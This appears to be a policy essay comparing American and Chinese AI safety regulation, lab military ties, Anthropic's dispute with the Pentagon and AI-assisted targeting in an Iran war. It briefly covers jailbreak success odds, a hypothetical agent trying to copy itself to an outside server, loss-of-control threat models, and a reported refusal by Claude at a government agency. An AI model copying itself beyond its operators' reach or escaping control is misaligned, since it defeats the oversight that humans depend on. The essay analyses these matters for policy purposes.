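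Part of the answer is that the official tests check how a model answers a fixed set of questions, most of them about content that the state or the law forbids, while a jailbreaker keeps changing the question until one version works. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests would pass the official refusal test. But if an attacker words the same request in 20 ways, each with an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.95^20). This also helps explain why DeepSeek's R1 did much better in China Unicom's test than against Cisco's attacks.

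Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional tests of safety guardrails. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, quotes him and describes a remedy in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. If the spot checks included determined attempts to jailbreak a model, they would fill much of this gap.

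The China Media Project blames the government's priorities as well. China has made open-source technology part of its national strategy since 2021, and Xi promised other countries more of it in November 2025. Strong protection against misuse could require labs to keep some models closed. The project found that companies and official industry groups had discussed the problem for most of 2025 without offering a concrete fix. It also cites an official commentary that said the 2025 framework would help Chinese AI win international trust and expand abroad.

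A ranking of AI risks by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, suggests similar priorities. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises his article, which lists six risks and puts political security first, ahead of cyberattacks, leaks of secrets and the military use of AI. The list does not include loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank does discuss loss of control, but gives it medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. That finding could influence policy more than foreign criticism because it comes from a state-affiliated organisation.

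The essay's explanation has weaknesses. It compares rules with safeguards as they were in 2025, and newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 refuse most openly malicious hacking requests. The American record also doesn't show that a lack of regulation makes models safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had more money, more safety researchers and customers who could sue them, and they could monitor their users. DeepSeek might have had even weaker safeguards without Chinese regulation. The evidence does show that the number of rules a country has is a poor measure of how well it protects people from dangerous AI.

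### What state control does well

Chinese labs must meet some duties that American labs can decline. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 Safety Index thought that China's binding rules gave its companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators, such as labelling and incident reporting. The advantage is real for the harms that those rules cover, but all three Chinese companies still failed on risk assessment in the index's next edition.

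Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts go further. They see their own system as fairly complete, with several agencies covering different industries and parts of the supply chain, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework, and they wonder why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety. That is a fair question about the law, but American labs, which US law barely regulates, publish much more about their most dangerous models than Chinese labs do.

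The other advantage of Chinese oversight is speed. The CAC can refuse a filing or suspend a service, and Chinese companies rarely challenge such orders in court. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the CAC announced a security review of the company. Two days later, it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. If officials learned that a new Kimi model was dangerous, they could probably block it from the Chinese market within days, and Moonshot would be unlikely to publish the weights against their wishes.

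But this power works only if officials learn about the danger in time. They don't routinely test models for biological or hacking risks before release, and a lab can't report a dangerous ability it never looked for. Existing Didi users could keep using the app after it left the stores. People could likewise keep using model weights they had already downloaded, which, unlike Didi, don't depend on servers the company controls.

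Officials who can stop a dangerous model in two days could also use that power for reasons other than safety, such as blocking an embarrassing model. If the CAC suspended a model without explanation, foreign users wouldn't know whether to stop using their copies. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 caused similar confusion in the United States, but Anthropic could publish its own account the same day.

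### The push for stronger rules

Some Chinese experts want limits on the most capable AI systems. In an article that Colville describes in detail, Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it was certain to be controllable. The article appeared on 30 September 2026 in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. Zeng compared the possible catastrophe to Chernobyl and wrote that such a disaster is a matter of time if the world keeps putting competition before governance and hiding problems.

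Zeng wants safety built into the technology from the start, and people involved whenever AI improves itself. He opposes putting AI into every part of life. He also calls for clear duties for government, industry, researchers and the public, and for countries to agree on red lines. His proposals would cover training and internal use, where the present rules are weakest. They would also affect Z.ai, since the company's Tang Jie has said it is aiming for superintelligence and self-improving AI.

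Publication in *Study Times* matters almost as much as the argument. Many of the officials who read it have probably never met these ideas, and an article there suggests that the Party is willing to have its members consider them. Publication doesn't mean that the leadership agrees. The government's target of spreading AI through 70% of society and the economy conflicts directly with Zeng's advice to keep AI out of some areas of life.

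The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is poorly placed to enforce such limits. Leading institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to AI Safety in China. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and had no apparent role in testing models, which suggests it has no authority to request unreleased models from labs such as DeepSeek.

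CnAISDA may also be losing its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international body, proposed by Beijing, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI governance. The Jamestown Foundation reports that this body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, had 29 founding members by July 2026. If CnAISDA no longer has to represent China abroad, it could turn to testing, but someone would have to give it money, computing power and access to unreleased models.

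Another proposal is to write labs' frontier safety policies into China's emergency-management system. The government's high-level plans for public safety and emergencies already mention AI safety. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide to classifying and responding to AI security incidents, though it doesn't explicitly address the risks of frontier models.

Under such a system, a lab might have to call a named official as soon as an agent tried to copy itself to an outside server, even if the attempt caused no damage. The official could then ask other labs to look for the same behaviour. China has a lot of experience with this kind of mobilisation, and the approach would fill a gap in the incident-reporting measures, which apply only after damage occurs. The danger is that secrecy could keep the warning from foreign users of the same model. Colville notes that public information about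 emergencies in China has declined under Xi.

China is likely to introduce more AI regulation of some kind. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks people who see Beijing's response to the slowdown debate as dismissive overlook how much AI regulation it is already planning. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), promised to strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". The most useful sign of progress would be a rule requiring labs to test their strongest models before internal use, because testing would take up their time and chips, and current rules require nothing like it.

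### The two systems compared

China controls public chatbots more strictly, while American state laws address catastrophic risks more directly. Both countries depend heavily on the labs to notice when an unreleased model becomes dangerous.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | State laws, with California's in force and New York's from January 2027; federal testing is voluntary | National rules on public AI services, labels and incident reports; the framework and the agent opinions are guidance |
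| Duties tied to capability | Indirectly: California's law applies above 10^26 training operations | None that are mandatory; the framework recommends grading partly by level of intelligence |
| Training and internal use | Little: California asks how large labs protect unreleased weights, and no federal agency must examine internal tests | Little: rules on training data and ethics review of some research, but no required tests for dangerous abilities |
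| Public reporting | Large labs must publish a safety framework in California | Serious incidents go to the authorities, with no duty to tell the public |
| Independent testing | Voluntary federal tests; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Labs may do the required content tests themselves; officials want third-party checks and spot checks |
| Power to halt | Improvised: export controls took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 | Broad: the CAC can refuse a filing or suspend a service, but can't recall downloaded weights |

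## What each government could do with its labs' AI

A government strong enough to shut down a lab's model can usually also use it. Of the four kinds of harm, misuse by a lab's own government depends least on how careful the lab is.

Governments have always needed many people to carry out repression, including censors, informers and soldiers, and any of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. AI could take over much of this work. Suppose a government wants to read everything that 10 million people write and say, at 5,000 words a day each. If one person can read 120,000 words in a working day, it would need about 417,000 readers. A language model could do the same work by processing about 67 billion tokens a day, for less than $7,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens.

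### The case against Chinese control

Many Americans take it for granted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, would be worse in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) than in those of the US government (USG). Tomás B. (2025), who is neither American nor Chinese, asked for the reasoning behind this in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and related subjects.

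Erich Grunewald replied that voters, courts, a free press and independent organisations could stop someone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. China has far fewer such checks. Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, pointed out that American voters can change direction every few years, which would be valuable if AI upended the economy. Several people cited Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and of protesters in Hong Kong.

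Chinese law also gives companies little room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, but a company can fight the order publicly in court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone. DeepSeek could not do the same because no Chinese court is independent enough of the Party.

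Chinese police already use software to decide whom to watch. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered a police app from Xinjiang and reported in 2019 that it flagged residents for investigation for reasons as minor as using too much electricity. Beijing describes its policies there as counter-terrorism. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool for monitoring social media. In their sales material, the users promised that the tool would provide reports on foreign protests to Chinese security services, a claim OpenAI couldn't verify. Censorship is better documented, because the law requires every public chatbot in China to avoid forbidden political content.

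*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the longer term. Its Australian author concedes more to China than most critics do, suggesting that a government nobody could overthrow might have less reason to punish dissent, and that very capable AI might save a planned economy from disasters such as the Great Leap Forward. The author isn't confident about the first point, because secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control.

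The essay's main objection is that one Party's values might become permanent. Moral progress, such as better treatment of women and minorities, has depended on people being free to argue with those in power. It cites Taiwan as evidence that the problem is Party rule, not Chinese culture. People who can't remove their leaders have fewer ways to correct a bad decision about AI, in the near term as well as the long term. This part of the argument doesn't depend on forecasting a civilisation's distant future, which nobody can do.

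### The alleged military ties of Chinese labs

In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its trade blacklist for advancing China's military modernisation. The department did not publish its evidence, and the company said the decision had no factual basis.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies. Tencent has been on it since 2025, and the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military*. The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba because of its affiliation with China's industry ministry. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* explains that this reasoning relies on Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion and doesn't require a direct relationship with the armed forces.

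Alibaba denies being a military company or part of that policy, and the Chinese embassy called the list discriminatory, according to CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*. The Pentagon had already posted a similar list in February, before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, but quickly withdrew it with little explanation, according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants*. The timing suggests that diplomacy affects when companies are listed, though it doesn't show that the accusations are false.

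A ministry affiliation is weak evidence that Qwen helps the Chinese army. By that standard, the leading American labs would count as military companies, because the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025.

The Chinese army may not need a lab's cooperation to use its AI. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use. The Chinese army, or any other, could use the published weights of DeepSeek or Kimi in the same way.

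### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American labs used to keep more distance from the military. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

Anthropic worked with the military but kept limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February 2026 it refused Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to remove them, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 3 March, Hegseth barred the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws.

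Anthropic challenged both orders and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

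The government told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

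The Pentagon has a serious argument that letting a private supplier decide which operations its software will support gives an unelected executive a partial veto over an elected government. Hegseth could have met that concern by buying from someone else, but the order also lets him keep other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government kept using its own version of Claude after calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

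In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

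People who trust American institutions can take some comfort from the dispute. A lab refused the defence secretary, sued him, won one case and sold shares to the public in the same year, which is hard to imagine in China. But Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, and a smaller lab would probably give in to the same pressure. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also warns that the government may now be able to use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

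### AI targeting in the Iran war

The US military meanwhile used Claude in the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Claude ranked the targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for striking them, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

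American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total was 13,000 after a month. Staff had chosen and reviewed many of these targets long before the war, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target.

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the city of Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military compound. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the main target database.

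People disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials say that human analysts missed the school and that software comparing old and new images might have caught the mistake. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays that report, along with Palantir's reply that it isn't responsible for the underlying data. These accounts could both be true, since analysts could have made the original error and staff could then have trusted Maven to find it.

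No published evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, and the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says humans make the final decisions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons therefore would not have prevented the strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that meaningful human control is becoming harder to ensure because reviewers have so little time. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

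*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven's AI in strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

No comparable use of a Chinese lab's model is publicly known, but China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so the lack of a record is almost no evidence of how it would behave in one. The American record does show how the United States uses this technology in wartime.

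### Whether American checks would hold

The checks that Grunewald described operated during the Iran war, but slowly. More than 120 House Democrats and 46 Democratic senators asked the Pentagon about the school in March, and by late November it still hadn't released its findings. Voters responded sooner, and Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the November elections. None of this could help the children in Minab, and Iranians can't vote in American elections.

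Some checks are also weaker than they look. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before excluding Anthropic, but called the error harmless. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a language model could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone. Even Wagner, who prefers American leadership, wrote that Trump was trying to weaken the rule of law.

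Power could also end up with companies instead of a government. One participant in the LessWrong debate expected American billionaires to keep most of the wealth from AGI and thought the Chinese Communist Party was more likely to share it. Wagner answered that Xi Jinping opposes generous welfare payments and prefers to spend on industry and the military. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that AI companies and democratic governments might also abuse very powerful AI, though he put the Chinese Communist Party first on his list.

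These arguments all assume that somebody will control the technology. Tomás B. accepts this only for the sake of the question, and thinks the race between nations is probably the wrong way to look at AGI. If a system escapes its operators' control, it matters little whose values they hoped to give it. Wagner therefore wanted to know first which country's labs were more likely to build a system that does what its operators want. In 2025 he thought American labs were more likely to, but he had little evidence about China. Safety research there has grown considerably since.

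Grunewald added that a policy usually decides whether China gets AGI three to six months or six to 12 months after the United States, and rarely decides which of the two countries gets it. Even if Chinese control would be worse, the value of such a policy depends on how much those extra months would protect anyone.

### How the main fear changes the ranking

Two people can agree on every probability and still rank the countries differently if they disagree about how bad each outcome would be. This example uses invented probabilities and counts a total loss of control as 100 points of harm. The last two columns give the expected harm for two people who assign different amounts of harm to lasting repression.

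| Leading country | Chance of losing control | Chance of lasting repression | Harm if repression counts as 10 | Harm if repression counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 5% | 10.5 | 15 |
| China | 6% | 20% | 8 | 26 |

Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would rank the United States as more dangerous, while someone who thinks lasting repression is just as bad would choose China. With these probabilities, the ranking switches when lasting repression counts as about 27 points.

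Both fears can also count against the same country. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would rush, making loss of control more likely. If that raised China's figure in the table from 6% to 12%, China would be the more dangerous leader for both people.

Which government a person has more reason to fear also depends on who they are and where they live. An Iranian has reason to fear the United States, which has already used AI to bomb Iran, while a Uyghur in exile has more reason to fear China, whose government has used software to pick out Uyghurs for investigation.

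### What chip controls and laws can change

Chip controls do little against surveillance because it needs few chips. A small model with 10 billion weights could process the words that all 1.4 billion people in China produce each day on about 7,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed. Turning speech into text would take more chips, but 7,000 H100s provide less than 0.2% of the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates is available to Chinese companies. China could easily supply that many chips itself.

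The chip controls matter more for uses that need frontier models or huge numbers of agents, such as large hacking campaigns or automated weapons research. They may delay those uses, though the Chinese state could supply its army first and leave commercial labs short of chips. The controls also don't restrain the American government, and they increase its power relative to others, which is an advantage only for people who trust it with that power.

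American law could do more to limit the US government's misuse of AI. The frontier safety laws and bills mainly regulate developers, while the Pentagon dispute was about what a government customer may do. Congress could require a human decision before any lethal strike, or a warrant before an agency analyses purchased data about Americans. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and a lab that insisted on the same limit would no longer be defying the government. Congress could also order the Pentagon to publish investigations like the one into Minab, so that outsiders could judge whether the targeting software made mistakes more or less likely.

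China's 2021 privacy law limits what personal data companies may collect, and Beijing can punish local officials who abuse their access to it. But if the Party's leaders want Alibaba or DeepSeek to help them watch their critics, no court or opposition party can make them obey the law.
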